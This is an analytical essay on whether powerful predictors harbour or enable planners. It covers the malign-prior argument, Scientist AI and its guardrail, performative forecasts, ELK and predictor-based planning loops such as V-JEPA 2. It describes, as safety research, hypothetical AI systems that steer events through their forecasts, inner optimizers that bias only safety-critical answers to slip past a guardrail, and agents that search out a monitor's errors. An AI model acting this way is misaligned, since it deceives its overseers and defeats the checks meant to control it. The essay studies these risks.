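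6. These beings may therefore control much of the prior's weight when an important decision arrives, and can then change the prediction to suit themselves.

The fifth premise is the surprising one, because simulating another universe seems a roundabout way to predict a camera's output. Xu replies that the shortest program is often roundabout, and illustrates this with an invented version of the programming language Python. In this version, every letter outside quotation marks must be written ten times in a row, so the command "print" takes 50 letters. The command "exec" runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to spell out "exec" in 40 letters and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks.

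An honest program has to describe our universe and then specify where in it the camera is, but the reasoners' program can omit the location because the reasoners look for it themselves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to describe a universe that gives rise to reasoners. The lower figure is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Xu expects the observations leading up to an important decision to contain at least a million bytes of information.

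The reasoners can also concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu supposes that they care about one universe in a million to one in a billion, where people use a version of the prior that favours their program, and about one decision in a thousand within those universes. Concentrating on these decisions would multiply the reasoners' weight there by $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, the same advantage as shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. These numbers are guesses, and the argument depends heavily on them.

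### Objections to the argument

The predictor's error bound does not rule out this kind of manipulation, because it allows a large error to come late. Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits, the reasoners' program has 990, and the two agree for the first million steps but disagree at the next. The reasoners' program has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times as much weight, so the predictor gives that program's false prediction a probability of about 0.999. The squared error is about 1, well within the limit of 347 calculated in the first section. The observation at that step eliminates the reasoners' program, but this does not help if someone has already made an irreversible decision based on the prediction.

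Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches, because the switch follows from what the simulated beings decide and doesn't have to be written into the program. Xu also argues that beings with opposing aims might not cancel each other out, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe might dominate.

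The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, points out that the prior is incomputable, so reasoners inside an ordinary program can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would favour fast programs, and theirs, which simulates whole universes, would be too slow to influence it. So they couldn't both influence a prior and predict how it would be used.

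A commenter replied that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will weigh the panel's advice without fully simulating the government and the other nine experts. This is a fair answer to the problem of incomputability, but not to the problem of speed. A "speed prior", which Xu also discusses, penalizes a program by one bit for each doubling of its running time. A run of $10^{30}$ steps would be penalized by about 100 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 bits gained by specializing. An honest program that simulated the whole universe would incur a similar penalty, but an honest program that used quick approximations would not.

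Cole Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument but later took it more seriously. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains that Solomonoff's predictor does not assume that it runs on a computer. People who build a predictor know that its data come from a sensor that somebody chose to install, but the prior leaves this information out, as if the data could just as well come from the inside of a star. A hypothesis that explains why the data come from a decision-maker therefore gains an advantage that people would not give it.

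Wyeth still thinks that the prior is probably not malign in practice. For it to be malign, the other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power for the simulations, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit. Their program also loses weight as important moments pass without interference.

### An honest oracle that reasons about simulators

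The argument does not need Solomonoff's prior. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives an example in which humans ask an oracle whether their president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. The oracle's only goal is to predict accurately, but it suspects that it is in a simulation run by beings who want real oracles to recommend giving in.

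Suppose that in reality the president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.3. The oracle assigns probability 0.8 to being in a simulation that will show approval only if the humans give in. It therefore predicts approval with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 after war and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.86 after giving in. The humans give in, as the simulators wanted.

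Matolcsi attributes much of the problem to the humans asking for a probability when they needed an expected value. If the decision matters a thousand times more in reality than in a simulation, war scores 0.18 and giving in scores only about 0.06. The humans would then choose war, with no change to the oracle's beliefs.

The oracle in this example models planners but does not try to influence outcomes itself. It would make the same forecast if no one were going to read it. The simulators do try to influence outcomes, and they succeed only if the oracle predicts that they will. Matolcsi and Xu both doubt that the problem matters much for real systems. Still, the argument is a reason not to assume that no planner has shaped a predictor's forecasts just because the predictor's formula contains no planner.

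### Choosing what to compute

A predictor with limited time has to decide what to calculate, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which runs every program. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of such decisions, called metareasoning, around 1990. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus whatever is lost by the delay.

For example, suppose a predictor has one minute to say whether White can force a win in a chess position, and initially assigns this a probability of one half. It has time to examine either White's checks, which would settle the question with probability 0.6, or quieter moves, which would settle it with probability 0.2. If it has to guess whenever the question remains open, it should examine the checks, because doing so gives it a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 chance of being right, compared with 0.6 for the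 quieter moves.

This calculation has all the parts of a planner: options, predicted results and a way to rank them. The calculation itself takes time, so a perfect metareasoner would have to decide how long to spend on it, and that decision would take time too. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress with simplifications, such as estimating the value of one computation at a time.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that to find an idea that is not in its data, a system has to try out lines of thought, notice which look promising, and pursue them. On this view, the system must choose thoughts much as an agent chooses actions, and learning to predict existing records is not enough.

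Both arguments make it plausible that a powerful predictor would contain goal-directed search, but neither proves that it must choose its computations while it runs. A standard transformer performs the same number of operations for each word it predicts, and training fixes those operations in advance.

Searching for an answer is also different from steering events. In the chess example, the predictor ranks computations by how much they would improve its answer, and the ranking doesn't include the effects of announcing that answer. If the predictor also tried to make its later forecasts accurate, the ranking would include those effects, because announcing something that made the game simpler could improve those forecasts.

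### Thinking ahead to a later word

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, but it may have to consider later words to predict the next one accurately. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the example "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model might complete with "an accountant". If the model expects "accountant" with probability 0.8 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.2, it should predict "an" with probability 0.8 and "a" with probability 0.2.

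Hanna and Ameisen say a model is doing latent planning if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the model's internal activity is not enough. For example, a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't plan, even though its future outputs are predictable.

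Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest was usually right when the correct article was "an". Switching off the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely in the models that succeeded. Amplifying those features fivefold made "an" much more likely in the models that failed, so even some of the weaker models had part of the mechanism.

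### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming poetry requires a model to look further ahead. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and features for that word were active before it had written any of the line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a different line that led sensibly to "green". This changed the earlier words as well as the last one, so the model was working backward from the planned ending as well as planning ahead.

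Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the earlier words in the second line did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The models mostly wrote the second line without preparing for its ending, and retrieved the rhyme as they neared the end.

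Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the place where models keep this information. They took a model's internal activity while it read a line with a different rhyme and inserted it at one position in the original prompt, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Then they measured how often the second line followed the inserted rhyme:

| Model | Activity replaced at the last word | Activity replaced at the line break |
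|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the largest model of each family, Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme better from activity at the line break than from activity at the first word of the second line. But of the 14 models they tested, only Gemma-3 27B used the information stored at the line break. The others kept using the last word of the first line. In Gemma, five attention heads, which move information between positions, accounted for most of the effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are imprecise, but the contrast between the models is clear.

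*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a plan. A model can represent the constraint that its line must rhyme with "grab it" before it has selected "rabbit".

These experiments provide little evidence about what training on prediction alone produces. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training as an assistant, and the Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main tests had further training to follow instructions. Ma and Rui do not say whether their models had such training.

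Hanna and Ameisen suspect that learning to predict text creates little pressure to plan, because the model continues from the real text rather than its own output. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", it still sees "an" in the text, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. A model rewarded for its own writing, however, has to continue from its mistake.

The experiments also do not show steering. A poet who writes the first line of a couplet probably has a rhyme in mind, so a good predictor of poetry should represent that plan. The "rabbit" features could be such a representation, or they could belong to a system that picks words to please its reader. Changing the features would have the same result in both cases.

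### Simulators and the characters they produce

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, to physics engines. On this account, a base model simulates whatever process might have produced the text so far, including people with goals, but does not share those goals. For example, it continues a swindler's letter persuasively because a swindler would, but if it is given the start of a warning about the same person, it argues against trusting the swindler.

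In the terms of the chess example, the model is modelling a planner. The swindler's words may still deceive a reader of the letter, just as the reasoners in the malign-prior argument may influence a user of the prior. In both cases, the predictor's output has effects chosen by a planner inside one of its hypotheses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A scientist writing a paper only has to report what an experiment found, while a model predicting the results section has to work out what the experiment would find. The model may therefore need abilities that none of the people it imitates has, and a search that finds the results would belong to the model, not to them. We can't infer what the model computes, or how capable it is, from the people it imitates.

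A few conversations aren't enough to tell whether a model has a goal or is simulating a character with that goal. Prompts that call for characters with opposing aims would give better evidence. If the same aim kept influencing the text whichever character was speaking, it would be hard to attribute that aim to the characters.

The account fits base models best. When developers reward a model for its answers as an assistant, they favour one character over the others and may also change how the model selects words. The resulting goals need not match those of any writer in the original data.

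## Is a general predictor safe when the planner is withheld?

If a base model simulates people with goals but has none of its own, developers might get many of the benefits of advanced AI by building a very capable predictor without adding a planner. People could ask it whether a drug will work or a bridge will hold, then decide for themselves what to do.

### Oracles and tools

This hope predates today's language models. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

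The same year, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a "tool AI" and compared it to Google Maps. Google Maps works out a fast route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps already contains a planner, which is harmless because a short journey is an easy goal to define. A tool that recommended ways to cure a disease would search a far larger space of plans, and its users could not foresee everything a plan would do.

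Karnofsky's tool leaves out only the last step, carrying out the plan. A pure predictor would leave out the search for plans as well. The argument that it would be safe has three premises:

1. Developers can train a general predictor without giving it a goal.
2. Nothing in such a predictor chooses outputs for their effects.
3. The way people use the predictor does not supply the missing planner.
4. So a general predictor is safe from misalignment, meaning that it will not steer events towards outcomes its developers and users did not intend.

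The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has developed this argument furthest. He and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In June of that year he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build the system (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave a formal argument for Scientist AI's safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Scientist AI is an attempt to train a predictor that is unlikely to develop preferences, whereas earlier work on oracles was mostly about how to contain a superintelligence that already existed.

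### Learning from people without adopting their goals

A problem with the first premise is that most of what a general predictor could learn from is text written by people with goals. A model that learns to continue such text may also learn to pursue those goals.

Scientist AI's predictor would learn from two kinds of statements, each either true or false. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time. "The Earth is flat" would enter the data only as a record that someone claimed it. The truth of the claim would be a latent variable, which the predictor must infer because nobody has observed it directly.

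Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1/2, and a newspaper would print it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Seeing it in print raises its probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. A source that would print the claim whether or not it were true leaves the probability at 1/2. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with posts saying that the Earth is flat. A model that imitates text would start to repeat the claim, whereas their predictor would mainly learn about the people who post such things.

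Few records outside science count as factual observations, so the predictor might never learn to handle plain statements of fact about most subjects. To prevent this, the design includes a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for a record. When the record is that someone claimed X, one of these statements must be "X is true", and the predictor has to give it a probability. Users can then ask whether X is true instead of asking what a person would say about it.

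The predictor's answer to question $y$ in context $x$ is $Q(y\mid x)$. Training minimizes an error that is zero only if every answer equals $P_n(y\mid x)$, the Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of $n$ records. Like Solomonoff's predictor, $P_n$ depends only on a prior and the data, and it doesn't rank outcomes by desirability.

Some critics doubt that a system can learn about causes without acting. Observational records often fit several causal theories, as the expert's records did in the box game from the third section. Scientist AI could also learn from experiments that people have run and from people's descriptions of causes, which are usually correct, and it could assume that causes come before their effects. But this information helps most with questions that resemble past experiments, and a safety system must also judge actions that nobody has tried.

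If two theories fit all the records equally well, the predictor would average their predictions and would not search for an experiment to decide between them. If one theory puts the chance that an action causes an accident at 0.01 and the other puts it at 0.5, equal weights give 0.255. A cautious user would then avoid the action, which is safe but may needlessly give up its benefits if the first theory is right.

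### Training that ignores consequences

The second premise does not follow from the first, because an accurate predictor can still steer events. Bengio and colleagues show this with a toy world in which a number goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor publishes a probability that the number will go up, and if that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the number goes up with exactly that probability. A predictor that forecasts 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above 10 will keep the number near 10, and all its forecasts will be correct.

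Bengio and his colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, which never selects a predictor based on the effects its predictions have once deployed. The measure of error, the updates and the choice between saved versions may depend only on the fixed data. The predictor still learns to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of publishing its own answers. Training penalizes inaccurate forecasts of harm but does not penalize the predictor for any harm its predictions cause.

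Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, divides the requirement into two conditions. The predictor must not learn from live interaction with the world, and its training must not take anticipated interactions into account. Otherwise it might learn to give biased answers that persuade engineers to provide more computing power, because the extra power would reduce its later errors.

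The formal definition uses symmetries, which are relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Exchanging up and down in the toy world is one example. A consequence-invariant predictor must give the same answers after the exchange. If it pushes the number up from 5, it must push it down from −5, so it cannot draw the number towards 10 from every starting point. However, it can draw the number towards 0, which the exchange leaves in place. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that the protection is weaker when there are fewer suitable symmetries.

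They prove that the posterior $P_n$ is consequence-invariant. A partly trained network almost certainly isn't, so they require only that the training process treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. They concede that this requirement is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Forecasts can influence events even if the forecaster has no wish to. Suppose that if the published forecast of a bank's failure is below 0.5, depositors will leave their money in the bank and it will fail with probability 0.05. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, they will withdraw their money and the bank will fail with probability 0.95. A forecast of either 0.05 or 0.95 would then be correct if published.

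Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. A published forecast $q$ is consistent if it is still the predictor's answer once the effect of publishing it is taken into account:

$$q = Q\bigl(y\mid x,\,do(\tilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\bigr).$$

Here $\tilde Q$ is the published forecast, and $do$ marks it as an intervention. The bank's two consistent forecasts are equally accurate, since both have an expected squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. But if a high forecast raised the probability of failure to 0.99, the correct high forecast would have an expected squared error of only 0.0099. A developer who trained the predictor on the results of its published forecasts would then reward it for ruining the bank. Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive because the data are fixed before anyone publishes a forecast.

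In Scientist AI, the choice of which forecast to publish is made by the scaffold, ordinary code that surrounds the predictor and follows rules people can inspect. One acceptable rule is to prefer the forecast with less predicted harm, which here is 0.05. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future, but that doesn't help with the bank, because 0.05 and 0.95 are equally confident. Any rule for choosing between them affects whether the bank survives. If the rule compares predicted harm, the designers have built a very small planner, with two options and a goal that anyone can read.

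There may also be no consistent forecast. Suppose a low forecast makes the bank careless, so that it fails with probability 0.8, while a high one prompts a rescue that lowers the probability to 0.2. Every forecast is then wrong once published, and the scaffold searches for the one closest to the resulting probability. That is a forecast of 0.5, which is off by about 0.3.

### Counterfactual oracles

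In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to avoid the problem. Their counterfactual oracle occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone, and its developers score it only on those occasions. It can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

If the bank would fail with probability 0.1 when nobody sees a forecast, the oracle answers 0.1. Publishing that answer lowers the true probability to 0.05, so the forecast is slightly too high for people who read it. The error can be much larger for a disaster that a warning would prevent, because the oracle would still predict the disaster after everyone had acted on the warning. The method also scores only hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred stays hidden, 10,000 questions provide only 100 scores.

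Scientist AI would use a related kind of question during training. The predictor must estimate how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 0.1, if it were 0.9, and so on. The right answers, 0.05 and 0.95, don't depend on which forecast the predictor would publish, so favouring one outcome gives it no advantage. But only one forecast can be published each time, so nobody sees what would have happened under the others. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

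### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even if $P_n$ is a safe target, training never fully reaches it. The main theorem of the 2026 argument concerns the chance that training produces an imperfect predictor whose errors cause serious harm.

The theorem assumes a guardrail. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Suppose the harm is the bank's failure, which has probability 0.1 if no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast of 0.95 would raise the log-odds by about 5.1, while publishing 0.05 would lower them. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail allows only the second forecast.

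A predictor counts as dangerous if its use behind the guardrail still raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, as judged by $P_n$. Bengio and colleagues prove that at every stage of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training error, so that predictors in the same band are about equally far from $P_n$ overall. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If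 training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

The proof is that, after training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all bands is too. The theorem does not establish that this product is extremely small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as showing that, under stated conditions, the chance of a dangerous system is extremely small.

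The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small starts from the observation that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. Suppose a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot that talks to 100 users, and a wrong safety judgement would matter at 100 points in each user's conversation. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio made a similar calculation for Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$.

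On this account, $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because consequence-invariant training gives the network no information about which predictors cause harm. Training could still favor dangerous predictors, but only if some feature that improves accuracy happened to correlate with danger.

| Assumption | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Training gets close to $P_n$ | Assumed, given enough computation |
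| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning for the predictor | Informal arguments and proposed tests |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | An argument from geometry, not yet established for any specific harm |
| Training does not favour them within a band | An argument from consequence invariance |
| The guardrail would keep total risk low if it used $P_n$ itself | Designers must check or assume it for each use |

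The last assumption is needed because small risks can accumulate. Suppose a harm has a probability of 0.1%, and each of 100 released answers raises its log-odds by 0.05, an increase well below the threshold. If the increases add up, the probability rises to about 13%.

### Many errors from one cause

The figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ depends on the errors being independent. The theorem does not require this assumption, and Bengio and colleagues use it only to give a sense of scale. Errors that serve a goal would not be independent. A network might have one internal feature that lowers its estimates of harm whenever a certain chatbot is speaking, and that feature would produce all 10,000 errors. If one network in 100 million had such a feature, the dangerous fraction would be at least $10^{-8}$. This is still small, but training would have to multiply it by a much smaller factor to make it worrying.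 The geometric argument has a similar, acknowledged weakness, since dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors hardly affected the training error.

A likely source of such errors is an inner optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for outputs that serve some goal, which may differ from its training goal. The previous section gave reasons to think that a powerful predictor might search internally to predict well. If that search came to serve a goal other than prediction, the network could answer nearly everything accurately and bias only the few answers that mattered to that goal.

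Bengio and his colleagues reply that the goal would either appear in the Explainer's reasoning, where people could find it, or require a coordinated pattern of errors of the kind the bound covers. They also require that a meaningful share of training questions concern safety. But if that share is 1% and the network gets one in a thousand of those questions wrong, these mistakes make up only one in 100,000 of all its answers. They would barely change the training error, so the safety case would again depend on the two factors being small.

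Chess provides some evidence that training can find functions with an extremely rare effect without ever measuring that effect. Random moves almost never beat a strong player, yet Ruoss and colleagues' transformer reached grandmaster level by learning to predict Stockfish's evaluations, without being rewarded for winning games. The comparison is imperfect because the transformer won by evaluating positions accurately, while a dangerous predictor has to be inaccurate about harm. Training reduces inaccuracy, but only on questions that resemble the ones it includes.

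Experiments could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too large, for example if researchers searched a narrow band and found many dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues note that a failed search would not prove that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, and that neither factor can be calculated directly in practice. The most important bands are also the hardest to sample, because a network with random weights is almost never accurate.

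The target itself might also be open to manipulation, because a posterior can give weight to hypotheses that contain hostile reasoners, as in the malign-prior argument. The 2026 paper argues that such a hypothesis would show up in the predictor's explanations and raise its estimates of harm, so the guardrail would withhold more. This defense works best if the reasoners' plans lead to the specified harm, and less well if they want people to choose a course of action that looks harmless.

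### Does the predictor report what it has worked out?

A predictor might contain the right answer in its internal activity and still give a different one. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting the right answer eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose a camera watches a jewel in a vault, and a thief tapes a photograph of the jewel over the lens. A predictor asked whether the jewel is still there could report the truth or report what someone watching the screen would believe. These two rules give the same answer on every record in which the watchers were right. The second is also easy to learn, because the predictor already has to model people's beliefs to predict what they say.

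Scientist AI relies on the Explainer's statements to favour the first rule. The statement "The jewel is in the vault" has to help explain a weight sensor's reading, next month's inventory and conflicting reports. A variable that tracked only the watchers' beliefs would explain these records badly. This argument is reasonable where such independent evidence is plentiful, but weaker for facts that people can learn about in only one way.

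Bengio argues that safety requires less than a full solution to the problem, which he does not claim to have. He expects that a predictor with enough data and computation will sometimes answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth, but will not state falsehoods with confidence. The same approach can apply to uncertain events. Even if it is impossible to know whether an action will cause harm, there is a definite answer to whether the probability of harm under $P_n$ is below 0.01. If the predictor isn't confident that the probability is that low, people should not take the action.

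This guarantee holds only in the limit and for the kinds of questions people actually ask. At any finite stage, the predictor may give confident wrong answers to some rare questions. That matters if an untrusted agent proposes actions until the guardrail approves one, because its search can find the predictor's errors, just as planners exploit errors in a learned world model. Bengio acknowledged that designers would have to build agents that don't exploit the guardrail this way. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, he mentioned the risk that the latent statements would drift from their ordinary meanings.

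### What deployment can add

The third premise depends more on people than on the network. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail that assesses an agent's proposal to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the patch's likely consequences, and separate code compares them with fixed limits before allowing the installation. The agent does the planning and the predictor supplies the estimates for a veto, so the whole system is an agent even if the predictor is not.

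Users can also get plans by asking questions. An accurate answer to "What steps would cure this cancer?" might include building a powerful agent, and someone might build it. If a user asks what a brilliant chemist would do next, the predictor imitates the chemist, including the chemist's goals. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents would behave. These limits make misuse harder, but they exclude many useful questions, because forecasts about markets, epidemics and laws depend on what people will do. They also don't stop someone from asking about the consequences of many actions in turn and picking the best one, which the next section examines.

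Selection by consequences can also return after training. Under the rules, developers may add the observed effects of one predictor to the data for a later one, as ordinary records. But a company that abandons every version whose customers were unhappy with the results is choosing predictors for their effects, even if each training run followed the rules. Consequence invariance therefore has to cover the organization's decisions as well as its training code.

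Bengio and colleagues defend a safety claim that covers only misalignment arising within the predictor. They exclude people who use honest forecasts to do harm, agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that influence one another. They also exclude questions, training data or priors engineered to cause harm, and mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Those mistakes could be serious. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, $P_n$ may give it a tiny probability, and a perfect copy of $P_n$ would let the dangerous action through.

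Scientist AI would also have to be about as capable as the systems it oversees. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The article puts LawZero's funding at $30 million. Bengio hoped to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. Critics expect a predictor that cannot run its own experiments to fall behind agents that can. The 2026 paper replies that the scaffold can search databases and run programs on the predictor's behalf, as long as it uses the results only to improve the answer to the current question.

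So far, the case for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scale, but they give no results. The full design uses a network trained from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. A cheaper first experiment would retrain an existing model on data that separates claims from facts. Researchers could then ask it matched pairs of questions, one about whether a statement is true and one about whether people would say it is. If the answers differed only where people are known to be wrong, this would be early evidence that the predictor had learned to distinguish what is true from what people say, and much of the argument depends on that distinction.

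## Adding a planner to a general predictor

Anyone who can query a predictor about the consequences of many actions can turn it into an agent by carrying out the action with the best predicted outcome. The less work this takes, the less safety developers gain by leaving the planner out.

### The shortest planning loop

A minimal planner needs a goal, a list of actions and a short program:

1. List every sequence of actions up to some length.
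2. Ask the predictor how likely the goal is if the agent carries out each sequence.
3. Take the first action of the sequence with the highest probability.
4. Add the action and its result to the history, and start again.

With ten actions and four steps, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences. If evaluating each one takes a millisecond, the agent decides in ten seconds. With eight steps, there are 100 million sequences, and a single decision takes more than a day.

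This loop is weaker than expectimax because it compares fixed action sequences, so in the two-world example it would play safe. Replanning after every step doesn't help, since the first action is already the wrong one. Expectimax would do better but would need more computation, because with two possible percepts per step it would have to consider 20⁴ = 160,000 histories.

The program can be short because the predictor estimates each plan's chance of success, and the loop only has to compare the estimates. These estimates must be interventional, meaning that they predict what would happen if the agent carried out the plan. Otherwise the loop will choose actions that merely tend to accompany success. The estimates must also be well calibrated for plans nobody has tried, so that plans given a 70% chance work about 70% of the time. Without that calibration, a search through 10,000 estimates will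 tend to pick ones that are too high.

The list of actions can also be hard to supply. The rules of chess provide one, but nobody has a list of ways to cure a disease. A program could try every 20-word instruction, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ of them. A practical loop might instead use the predictor to guess what an expert would suggest. Those suggestions would already reflect the expert's planning, and the loop would only choose among them.

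### V-JEPA 2

Most video doesn't record actions in a form that a planner could use. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* explains that a model trained on such video averages over whatever behaviour the video contains, which limits its use for planning. One remedy is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one state to the next. An agent can predict a video that ends at its goal and infer the actions from it, but the agent may be unable to bring about the predicted changes. A more direct remedy is to train a predictor that takes actions as inputs.

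Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, did this at Meta in two stages. They first trained a network to predict hidden parts of internet videos. The network predicted a representation of each hidden part, a list of numbers that summarizes it, instead of its pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. This stage used more than a million hours of video and no action data.

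In the second stage, they froze the part of the network that produces representations and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor learned what the next frame's representation would be after a given action. Each action was seven numbers giving the change in the hand's position, its orientation and the opening of its gripper. The recordings included failed attempts and had no rewards or task labels. Human operators chose the actions, so the predictor could have wrongly learned to treat closing the gripper as evidence that an object was in place, although the failed attempts should weaken that association.

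None of these data trained the planner, which is an older search procedure called the cross-entropy method. A person provides a picture of the goal, and the procedure looks for the actions $a_{1:T}$ that minimize

$$\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s,z)-z_g\rVert_1.$$

Here $s$ is the position of the robot's hand, and $z$ and $z_g$ are the representations of the current picture and the goal picture. $P$ is the predicted representation after $T$ actions, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The procedure draws 800 random candidates, then draws new ones close to the best of them, for ten rounds in all. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Planning one action ahead took 16 seconds on a single graphics processor.

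Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations. Octo had already learned from over a million recorded robot runs, and they trained it further on the full collection that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
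| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

They also ran the search with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and then on the robot recordings. Cosmos needed four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates, and never completed a pick-and-place task. The search was the same, so the difference came from the predictor and how many candidates it could evaluate in a reasonable time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites work that attributes this approach's success to combining action inputs with predicting representations.

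People still did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The program switched to the second picture after four steps and to the third after ten more. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which way each action will move the arm.

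### Planning further ahead

Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, improved the representations and trained a predictor of the same design on them. The robot's success at grasping a cup rose from 60% to 70%, and to 80% when it planned eight steps ahead. The earlier model had done worse with longer plans. With ten trials per condition, each gain is one extra successful grasp, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves.

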